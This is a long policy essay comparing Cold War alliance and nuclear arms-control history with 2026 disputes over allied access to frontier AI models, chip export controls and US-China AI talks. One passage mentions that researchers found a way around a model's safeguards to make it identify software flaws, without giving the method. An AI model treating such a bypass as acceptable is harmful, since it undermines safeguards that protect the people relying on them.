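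Suppose a protector can make either a firm or a vague promise to defend an ally. With the firm promise, there is a 10 per cent chance that the ally will leave the alliance and a 10 per cent chance that it will draw the protector into a war. With the vague promise, the chances are 40 and 2 per cent. If losing the ally counts as a loss of 50 and war as a loss of 100, the expected loss is 15 with the firm promise and 22 with the vague one, so the protector chooses the firm promise. If war counts as a loss of 400, the expected losses are 45 and 28, so it chooses the vague one. Something similar happened in NATO once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, which made the prospect of war worse for the United States.

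Snyder nevertheless thought the dilemma was fairly mild in the Cold War. Western Europe had no other possible protector, and the United States could not accept Soviet control of Western Europe. Neither side had much reason to fear that the other would leave, so they could quarrel for years without ending the alliance. He was writing mainly about NATO, and he warned that alliances outside Europe worked differently.

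### Britain and the McMahon Act

British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after the defeat of Japan. In August 1946 Congress, which did not know about the agreement, passed the Atomic Energy Act (the McMahon Act), which barred Americans from giving nuclear weapons information to any foreign country. Roosevelt was dead by then, and American officials had misfiled their copy of the agreement. Senator Brien McMahon, the law's sponsor, later told Churchill that he would not have written it that way if he had known of the wartime promises.

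In January 1947 a handful of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had already said that Britain must have one "whatever it costs", with a Union Jack on top of it. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In July 1958, nine months after Sputnik, Congress changed the law to let the United States share weapons designs with allies that had made substantial progress on their own, and only Britain qualified.

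The McMahon Act slowed Britain down and made it repeat American work. It did not preserve the American monopoly, because Soviet spies had already taken what they needed. Supporters of the law could point out that Klaus Fuchs, one of the most damaging spies, had come to Los Alamos with the British team. But other allies noticed that the 1958 terms for nuclear cooperation rewarded the one ally that had shown it could manage without American help.

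### France and the American guarantee

France had begun working towards a nuclear bomb before Charles de Gaulle returned to power in 1958. One reason was the Suez crisis of 1956, when American financial pressure helped force Britain and France to abandon their invasion of Egypt. France tested its first bomb in February 1960.

De Gaulle explained his doubts to Kennedy in Paris the next year, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961). Now that each superpower could destroy the other, he said, the United States would use nuclear weapons only if it felt its own territory directly threatened, and France would do the same once it had such weapons. He feared entrapment as well as abandonment, because a war fought with short-range nuclear weapons could devastate Europe and leave both superpowers unscathed.

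Kennedy replied that losing Europe would mean certain defeat for the United States, and that American troops were stationed there so that an attack on Europe would automatically be an attack on America. He then asked how France would convince the Germans that it would use its bomb to save them. De Gaulle answered that the Rhine is much narrower than the Atlantic.

Kennedy had the stronger argument about guarantees, because a French bomb would leave West Germany doubting France's protection as France had doubted America's. But de Gaulle also wanted France to be responsible for its own defence, which no guarantee could provide. He told Kennedy that the French would not obey a government that was not responsible for defending them, and he partly blamed NATO's integrated command for the state of mind of the generals who had just rebelled against him. France left that command in 1966 but stayed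 in the alliance, roughly as Snyder's theory would predict.

### Skybolt and the shared fleet

Britain had a bomb by 1960 but was struggling to afford a missile to carry it. It cancelled its own missile, Blue Streak, and arranged to buy Skybolt, an American missile to be launched from bombers. Late in 1962 Robert McNamara decided to cancel Skybolt after a run of failed tests, because the United States had better missiles. Washington saw this as a sensible saving, but it threatened to leave Britain without a credible nuclear force.

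In December 1962, Kennedy met Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, in the Bahamas and promised him Polaris missiles. Britain would build the submarines and warheads and assign them to NATO, except when "supreme national interests" were at stake. Kennedy offered France similar terms. De Gaulle refused in January 1963, and at the same press conference he vetoed Britain's entry into the European Economic Community because he thought Britain was too close to the Americans.

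American officials meanwhile promoted a Multilateral Force of 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, with crews from several NATO countries. They hoped it would give West Germany a share in nuclear defence without a German bomb. But the United States would have kept a veto over firing, so the fleet would not have reassured an ally that doubted American resolve. The Soviet Union also objected to any German role. President Johnson let the idea die after 1964. In 1966 NATO settled for the Nuclear Planning Group, a committee that gave allies a voice in planning how the United States might use its weapons, instead of a shared force.

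### Moscow, Beijing and the missing bomb

The Soviet Union shared much more with China, then withdrew its help. According to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*, Khrushchev at first hesitated to help because a Chinese bomb could erode Soviet superiority within the communist bloc. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) uses Chinese records to argue that he changed his mind in return for Mao's support in Soviet power struggles, whereas historians have often credited his belief in world revolution. In 1954 he agreed to help with peaceful nuclear energy. In 1957, after Mao backed him against rivals who had tried to remove him, he also agreed to help with uranium enrichment and warhead design, and promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb.

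Then, in the summer of 1958, China shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. The Soviet Union had a defence treaty with China, and the United States had one with Taiwan. Shen and Xia think the shelling persuaded Khrushchev that Mao was too belligerent to be trusted with nuclear weapons. China also failed to hand over an American Sidewinder missile it had captured. Mao was aggrieved too, because the Soviet Union had proposed a joint submarine fleet that July, which he took as an attempt to control China's coast.

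In a letter in June 1959, Moscow told Beijing that it would not send the model bomb, citing its talks with the West on banning nuclear tests. To China, its protector was abandoning it to please their common enemy. The last Soviet nuclear advisers had left by August 1960. China named its bomb project 596, after the year and month of the letter, and tested a bomb in October 1964. According to Shen and Xia, the withdrawal slowed the work considerably but may have strengthened Mao's determination.

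Ideology, the border with India and Mao's contempt for Khrushchev's diplomacy drove China and the Soviet Union apart, along with the dispute over the bomb. Still, years of Soviet help had given China the foundations of a nuclear industry, and ending that help gave China a reason to use them against Soviet wishes. Within ten years Soviet diplomats were asking how Washington would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites. Britain had stayed allied with the United States after a similar cut-off, but it needed American protection more than China needed Soviet protection.

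### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

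Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards that let the model identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the order denied the British and Japanese an ability to find those flaws that China already had. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though US government testers agreed that its safeguards were very strong.

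The order applied equally to Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). Stan's *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (2026) reports that Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, lobbied for an exemption, but a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release. In 1946, the United States similarly stopped sharing nuclear weapons information with Britain, which had helped develop the bomb.

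Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Mythos returned first to a set of American organisations. Australian security agencies had received a preview of Mythos two weeks before the ban but did not regain access at once, according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department could reimpose a licence requirement.

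The comparison with 1946 has limits. The McMahon Act shut Britain out for twelve years, while the 2026 order lasted 18 days and began with a worry about one model's safeguards. Officials acting in a hurry may not have thought about allies. But in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American agencies had tested them. An official called this the policy for "every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports the institute's director as saying that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 when it came out. The cut-off was only partial, because the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and published results in December from a pre-release version of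 Mythos 5.2.

### Renting instead of owning

When the Soviet Union withdrew its advisers from China, China kept the knowledge they had passed on. The United States can withdraw an AI model in an evening, because users usually reach it over the internet and don't have their own copy. Even Britain's present nuclear force, which depends on American Trident missiles, gives more independence than this kind of access. In 2014 the Trident Commission, a cross-party British inquiry, estimated that the force would probably last for months if the United States withdrew all cooperation. *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) compares the two kinds of dependence.

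Advanced AI should be easier to share with allies than nuclear weapons were, because a government that can withdraw access to a model risks less by granting it. The government can also use the threat of withdrawal to restrain the ally. But access that can be withdrawn does less to reassure an ally. One that builds its hospitals' cyber defences around such a model is most exposed in a crisis, when its interests and Washington's may differ.

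The Trump administration seems to value the leverage. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes access to models and chips as a new instrument of American influence, with an ally's standing depending on how much it helps America win the AI race. The administration signed the EU and several European governments up to Pax Silica, its programme for securing AI supply chains and minerals, while restricting their access to models. As NATO leaders prepared to meet in Ankara in July, Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, expected the argument over access to take place informally, outside the official sessions.

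### Ranked customers and indispensable suppliers

Washington had already ranked its partners for access to chips. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let 18 close partners, including Taiwan, buy almost freely. It would have limited sales to 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland, although most of them belonged to NATO. The Trump administration preferred to bargain country by country, an approach that could favour a rich partner without a defence treaty over a poorer ally with one. Al Majalla notes that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which plan to invest more than £100 billion in AI, made access to American chips a central subject of their talks with Trump.

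Snyder observed that during the Cold War, Western Europe depended directly on the United States, while the United States needed its allies only indirectly, to keep their territory and industry out of Soviet hands. The United States could have built its warheads without its allies, but it needs them to build its AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korean companies make most of the high-speed memory used with those chips, and Japanese companies supply much of the other chipmaking equipment.

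American officials have therefore had to persuade these allies to join the controls on China. The Netherlands has not licensed sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China since 2019, and both the Dutch and Japanese governments restricted more equipment in 2023. In December 2024 Washington extended its own rules to South Korean memory chips. In 2025 it moved to end the standing permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix ship American equipment to their factories in China, then replaced it with annual licences. Each company lost sales or certainty because of a policy that its own government had not designed.

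An ally that controls an essential part of the supply chain has less power than it might seem. ASML makes the light sources for its best machines in San Diego, so if the Netherlands imposed an embargo on America, Washington would soon impose one on ASML. In *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, the venture investor Judith Dada argues that any single country's leverage is also fragile because new technology can make it redundant. She recommends that middle powers bargain together for access to frontier models. This would give them more leverage, but Washington could offer any member better terms for leaving the group.

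### Building their own

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said after the June order that his country would be at fault only if it didn't "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg Law's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). Other governments drew similar conclusions. France's and Germany's intelligence agencies turned to European suppliers. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that a British minister told the House of Lords the aim was to offer technologies "that no one else can do without". The EU had already announced plans in 2025 for very large data centres, and South Korea is paying several companies to develop national models.

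European researchers disagree about whether this can work, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants an "Airbus moment", a joint investment like the one that created Europe's aircraft maker. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot match models like Mythos and should secure access to them through contracts tied to data centre investments and backed by trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says Mistral, the leading French developer, has fallen far behind and that Europe lacks the data centres and power stations to catch up.

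The scale of the task supports Röttger's position. According to Dada, Europe hosts 5 per cent of the world's AI compute and should aim for 20 per cent within five years. If world compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year over that period, Europe would have to multiply its own about 390 times to keep its present share, and nearly 1,600 times to reach the target. Britain's 1952 bomb could still destroy a city despite being years behind the American ones, but a chatbot that is years behind may be nearly useless against attackers who have a current one.

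An ally doesn't need the best model to be safer, though, just as de Gaulle never tried to match the American nuclear arsenal. A government with its own data centres and a model that can keep its hospitals and ministries running could manage for a few weeks without American AI, so Washington would gain less by threatening to cut off access. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns against relying on downloaded open-weight models for this, because companies may stop releasing them. Even so, such models give American allies an alternative that Western Europe lacked in Snyder's time.

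### Deals over allies' heads

Snyder thought two superpowers could improve relations with each other more easily than Grey could with Germany, because neither had to worry much about losing its allies. The allies may see such an improvement as a threat. In July 1971 Richard Nixon announced that he would visit Beijing, and Japan, which had followed American policy on China for two decades despite some political damage, got only minutes' notice.

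Allies have similar worries now. Dutch and Japanese companies gave up sales to China because Washington said that advanced chips there were a danger to everyone. Then, in December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in return for a share of the revenue. Allies whose companies lost sales can reasonably ask who will compensate them when the United States relaxes its own restrictions for money.

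The dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia shows how an ally can come under pressure from both the United States and China. Nexperia was Chinese-owned, so the American blacklist rule of 29 September 2025 covered it. The next day, the Dutch government took control of key decisions at the company, citing its chief executive's conduct. Court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that he would almost certainly have to leave if the company wanted an exemption. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers in Europe and Japan ran short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, after the truce between Trump and Xi, but the company remained divided.

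That month, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, a situation in which Japanese law would allow the country to fight. China retaliated against Japanese seafood and tourism. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Trump spoke to Xi and then advised Takaichi to lower her tone, though Tokyo denied that he gave this advice. If the report is right, Trump feared entrapment, and Japan had new reason to fear abandonment.

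### Taiwan

The United States has been trying to avoid entrapment by Taiwan since the 1950s. When it signed a defence treaty with Taiwan in 1954, it also got Chiang Kai-shek, Taiwan's ruler, to promise not to attack the mainland without American agreement. The shelling of Jinmen alarmed Eisenhower as well as Khrushchev, because Chiang had put a large part of his army on exposed islands next to the Chinese coast. Eisenhower defended the supply line to Jinmen, then pressed Chiang to declare that he would not rely on force to recover China.

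Taiwan also tried the British and French remedy of building its own bomb, starting secret work after China's first nuclear test. The United States, its protector, made it stop in the 1970s and again in 1988. Taiwan gave in because it was more exposed than Britain or France and had no other protector.

Many Taiwanese believe that the United States would have to defend the Taiwanese plants that make its AI chips, an idea they call the silicon shield. American officials consider this dependence on Taiwan dangerous. In September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that the United States make half of the chips it needs, and Taiwan's government rejected the idea. A trade deal in January 2026 nevertheless committed Taiwanese companies to invest $250 billion in the United States, and TSMC, Taiwan's main chipmaker, is building more plants in Arizona.

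Each new chip plant in Arizona makes a war over Taiwan less damaging to the United States and gives Taiwan more reason to fear abandonment. In the earlier example, the protector preferred a firm promise when it would lose 50 if it lost its ally and 100 if it fought. If new plants at home cut the first loss to 20, the firm promise has an expected loss of 12 and the vague one 10, so the protector prefers the vague promise even though war is no more dangerous than before. The plants will take years to build, and for now the United States still needs the ones in Taiwan.

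Taiwan cannot easily tell which way American policy is moving. The *Washington Post* reported in September 2025 that Trump had declined to approve more than $400 million in military aid to the island while he negotiated with Xi. In December his administration approved arms sales to Taiwan worth about $11 billion. Both decisions are compatible with a president who wants to deter China and also wants a deal with it. Snyder saw the same kind of mixed message in Grey's diplomacy. If China took the first decision as the better guide to American policy, it might conclude that the United States would not fight.

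### China's partners

China has little of this trouble, because it has few allies. Its only formal defence treaty is with North Korea, which has nuclear weapons and a record of alarming China. China uses technology to court other countries. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters planned for Shanghai, and it offers developing countries training and help with infrastructure. Al Majalla reports that China's trade partners in Africa and Asia are drawn to its cheaper, open-weight models. Microsoft, which competes with those models, estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere.

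A supplier cannot take back an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it, which makes the model more like a bomb than a rented service. If the Kenyan government ran a Chinese model on its own computers, Beijing could not cut off its access. Kenya would still need chips, though, and China has too few to export in large numbers. The government also might not be able to tell whether the developer had hidden something in the model.

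China may stop giving away its best models. In July 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by Al Majalla, Chinese officials were considering restricting foreigners' access to some of the country's advanced AI. Countries that chose Chinese models to avoid depending on Washington would keep the versions they had, but these would soon fall behind, and the countries would have to ask Beijing for newer ones.

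## What agreements between rivals require

Washington and Moscow never trusted each other, yet between 1963 and 1987 they signed several agreements that held for years. Each covered something that the two sides could check for themselves, or set limits that neither had much reason to break. Their first attempt, in 1946, covered all of atomic energy and failed.

### The Baruch Plan

The mines and plants that supply nuclear power stations can also supply bombs, so an inspector who finds one cannot tell what its owner intends. The Americans who drafted the 1946 plan faced this problem, and people who want to limit AI now face a similar one. In March 1946 a committee led by David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power company, proposed that an international authority should own the mines and run every dangerous plant itself. Any government that ran such a plant would then be in violation, whatever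 purpose it claimed.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, took the proposal to the United Nations that June and made it harder for Moscow to accept. Under his version, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs only in stages, once the authority was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later that countries should destroy their bombs first and set up checks afterwards. President Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. Ten members of the UN commission voted for the plan in December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. It then failed in the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

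Baruch's sequence would have required Soviet scientists to stop work while the Americans kept their bombs for years and their knowledge permanently. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have had to disarm relying on the promises of a closed country. Stalin had ordered a crash programme the previous August, and many historians doubt he would have accepted any plan that sent foreign inspectors across Soviet territory.

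### The hotline and the test ban

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter link, soon called the hotline. They chose text over speech so that each leader could read a careful translation before answering. The agreement limited no weapons, and it was easy to verify because operators sent test messages every hour and would notice if the line failed. Both sides could use the line, so neither gained more than the other.

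Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, first relied on the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israel attacked an American spy ship by mistake and American carriers sent aircraft towards it, Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes were only going to help the crew.

Less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other countries could detect those tests from a distance, but they could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so a full ban would have needed inspections. Moscow offered two or three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The treaty left out underground tests, and the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after it than before.

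A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is the closest Cold War parallel to the AI incident channel that Trump and Xi have agreed to set up. Each side promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised event that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and about unidentified objects on its warning systems. Each also promised notice of certain missile launches in the other's direction. The agreement specified which events required notice, and the two sides already had a hotline for sending it.

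### Counting launchers from space

By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles, so a freeze would not leave either side far behind. Both sides also had satellites that could count missile silos, so Moscow's refusal to admit inspectors mattered much less. In the two agreements they signed that May, they promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide missiles from them. Soviet secrecy was still so strict that General Nikolai Ogarkov asked an American negotiator not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians at the talks.

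The two sides limited launchers because they could count them. Satellite images cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, which is partly why the 1972 freeze left warheads out. Both countries added thousands of warheads during the rest of the decade.

Because a radar that warns of attack can also help guide interceptors, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking satellites, then admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty. The rule had made the violation detectable, though the dispute lasted six years.

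### Inspectors at the factory gate

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went much further. It allowed American inspectors to watch the gate of the missile factory at Votkinsk around the clock for up to thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors to do the same at a plant in Utah. Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked very similar. The inspectors therefore measured what left the factory and could X-ray part of a missile in its canister, which was enough to tell the two apart without dismantling them.

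The main change was in Moscow. Gorbachev had accepted inspections of military exercises in 1986 and was willing to give up far more missiles than the Americans did. The treaty also banned a whole class of weapons, so finding one of them after the deadline would prove a violation.

Early in 1987 the United States proposed inspections of almost any suspicious site at short notice. When the Soviet Union agreed, American intelligence agencies and weapons companies worried about having Soviet inspectors in their own buildings, and the government narrowed its proposal. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019.

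### When inspection helps an attacker

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain this reluctance in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Rivals could both save money by agreeing to build fewer arms, yet they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors have to see enough to prove that a state is keeping its promise, but what they see may also help its rival to attack.

Suppose a state that cheats on an agreement gains 40 if nobody notices and loses 60 if inspectors catch it. Cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of being caught is at least 40 per cent. Suppose also that its rival would attack if it were more than 75 per cent sure of success. Without inspections, the rival's chance of success is 50 per cent. Each 10-point increase in the chance of catching cheating raises the rival's chance of success by 7.5 points, because inspectors learn where the weapons are.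 Inspections good enough to prevent cheating would raise the rival's chance to 80 per cent, so the state refuses them.

If the weapons are hard to destroy even when the rival knows where they are, each 10 points of inspection might add only 2 points to the rival's chance, which would then rise to 58 per cent. The state could then safely let the inspectors in. A secure second strike therefore makes arms control easier as well as less urgent.

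Coe and Vaynman test the idea on the great powers between the world wars, the superpowers, and Iraq after 1991. Saddam Hussein said UN weapons inspectors were spying for his enemies, and he was partly right. American intelligence used the inspections to learn about the units that protected him, and American and British aircraft bombed some of those units in December 1998.

AI inspections would carry a risk of theft as well as attack. An inspector cannot steal a missile by measuring it, but a trained model fits on a few hard drives, and some of an AI company's most valuable secrets are ideas that a visitor could remember.

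### The dead zone and the cartel

In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, argue that two features of AI put it in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look almost the same, so compliance with a limit is hard to check from outside. AI is also used so widely across the economy and the armed forces that inspections would expose far more than they were meant to check.

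Nuclear technology has only the first problem. Enriching uranium for a power station looks much like the early stages of enriching it for a bomb, but nuclear plants are separate from other facilities, so an inspector from the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft by visiting a reactor. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think that proposals for an "IAEA for AI" rest on a false comparison.

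They also expect AI to move other weapons into the dead zone. A warship without a crew needs no cabins, so a cargo ship with AI navigation could carry missiles and look like any other cargo ship. But governments can make military and civilian versions of a technology easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the superpowers launched space rockets and nuclear missiles from similar pads. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in underground silos to protect them, while the space rockets stayed above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart.

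Vaynman and Volpe propose a similar arrangement for AI, a cartel in which a small group of leading states and companies sets rules for its members and stricter ones for everyone else. Members would put verifiable watermarks in military AI systems, or run them on special chips and separate networks, and submit to audits. Outsiders would have to adopt the same standards to get the technology. The model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates its members' nuclear exports and kept India out of that trade until 2008. Companies might join to win government contracts, avoid losing markets, or get state help with the cost of compliance.

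Under the proposal, a watermark shows that a system's owner has declared it military, but an officer could still plan an attack with an ordinary unmarked model. That use would not be visible from space, as a radar built in the wrong place was.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the cartel can work only if the first state to reach AGI gets no overwhelming chance to eliminate its rivals, if secret cheating brings no large or lasting advantage, and if the rules do not expose company secrets. It therefore suits the world James Fearon describes, in which nuclear weapons still protect their owners. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, the temptation to cheat would destroy it.

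### Counting chips

Vaynman and Volpe say that AI development lacks the choke points of technologies that need rare materials or specialised factories, and they cite DeepSeek's success despite the chip controls. This is the weakest part of their argument, because Taiwan's dominance in advanced chipmaking is a choke point, and a large data centre needs so much power and cooling that it is hard to hide. Even if inspectors can't examine AI itself, they might be able to count the machines that train it, as the superpowers used satellites to count missile launchers.

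A register could record each chip's serial number and owner, starting at the factory, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were where their owners said. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 1 per cent of them for a banned training run. If each chip kept a record of its use that its owner could not erase, inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one used in the run.

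Checking what the chips did is harder. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. The developer would hand over a record of the training run, and computers that both sides trusted would test whether the snapshots matched it. Inspectors could check the developer's account without seeing the model, much as the X-ray at Votkinsk showed which missile was in the canister. Mauricio Baker, who compared AI with nuclear verification the same year, concluded that governments could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear negotiators had managed, but only if they began preparing early. No rival governments have yet relied on a system like Shavit's.

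The register would miss undeclared chips, such as the smuggled ones that supply much of China's compute. Huawei's chips are made in Chinese factories, which China would have to open to inspection.

A limit on compute would also become less effective over time. Epoch AI has estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, a training run at the limit would perform as well after two years as a run nine times larger would have when the limit was set. The 1972 freeze had the same flaw, because it fixed the number of launchers while the warheads on them multiplied.

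The harder problem is political. Freezing compute at today's levels would lock in the large American lead, and Beijing would probably see that as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan, as a way to preserve an American advantage. An equal ceiling would require American companies to stop building while Chinese ones caught up. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union were each ahead in some kind of weapon, so both could accept unequal numbers. The nearest equivalent now might be China's lead in electricity and minerals against the American lead in chips, but an AI agreement would not normally limit electricity or minerals.

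### Geneva and Lima

The two governments have not come close to discussing any of this. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Biden and Xi had agreed in California the previous November. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) called the exchange "candid and constructive", and the Chinese side called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Both sides also complained, the Americans about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions. The meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, as China-US Focus (2024) had expected.

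In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that both countries should develop military AI prudently, but set no rule for doing so.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

The subject came up again in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model found many serious flaws in ordinary software. On 19 May, days after Trump's visit to Beijing, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to the Chinese government site gov.cn. Chinese opinion had been moving that way. In February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, had called for cooperation on catastrophic risks, according to the newsletter aisafetychina.

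The United States and China both sent economic officials to the first round of their AI talks. It took place in the United States in September, a few days after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry described it as part of the trade talks. It was the two countries' first official meeting devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office, according to Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*.

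Trump and Xi then met in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". It also announced a channel for "SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese version, Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), lists the same commitments as the seventh of eight points, but calls the subject artificial intelligence. Xinhua also reports that the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication soon.

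The texts match closely, which is some progress, since in Geneva the two sides had published only their own accounts of a conversation. But neither text defines an incident, and the term "SI" doesn't narrow the meaning because it covers AI of every kind. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements also leave out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert.

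Trump was clearer about what he would not do, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes." He put its lead at a year or more, about twice what most tests suggest. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that he wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

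Chinese officials speak more warmly of restraint but do not offer to act first. Foreign Minister Wang Yi has said that the brakes should be fitted before setting off. Li Yan (2026), who studies technology and security at a state think tank, calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma in which neither side will pause alone. Li proposes a system for warning of incidents, with red lines for the most dangerous behaviour, and says that governments should not use core technology as leverage. That last point is directed at the chip controls, which Washington refuses to discuss lifting.

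### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said his goals for the next round were for the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department issued its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies.

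Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said on American television that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

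That is broader than the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but weaker in form. No written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and the Chinese account mentions no limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. If one approval were enough, it might release a thousand drones that then choose their own targets. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

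Trump's own position is unclear. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In a Fox News interview after the meeting, he said that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work together on sensible rules, according to UDN's *川普稱與習近平對AI監管有共識 將合作制定安全規範*. The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, and the presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

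### A ceiling or a first step

Some people who favour the talks want to keep them narrow. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend that the two sides exchange technical practices on shared dangers such as cyberattacks and unreliable models, without negotiating. They would leave out export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. They also want real technical experts in each delegation, and think Geneva showed why this is necessary. Edelman, an American expert, says in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust.

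Others see the talks as the start of something larger. A Chinese commentator quoted by China Daily compares them to how Washington and Moscow reduced nuclear risks while competing fiercely, and calls cooperation "responsible self-protection". The Cold War dates seem to support the comparison, since the test ban followed the hotline within weeks and the missile agreements came nine years later.

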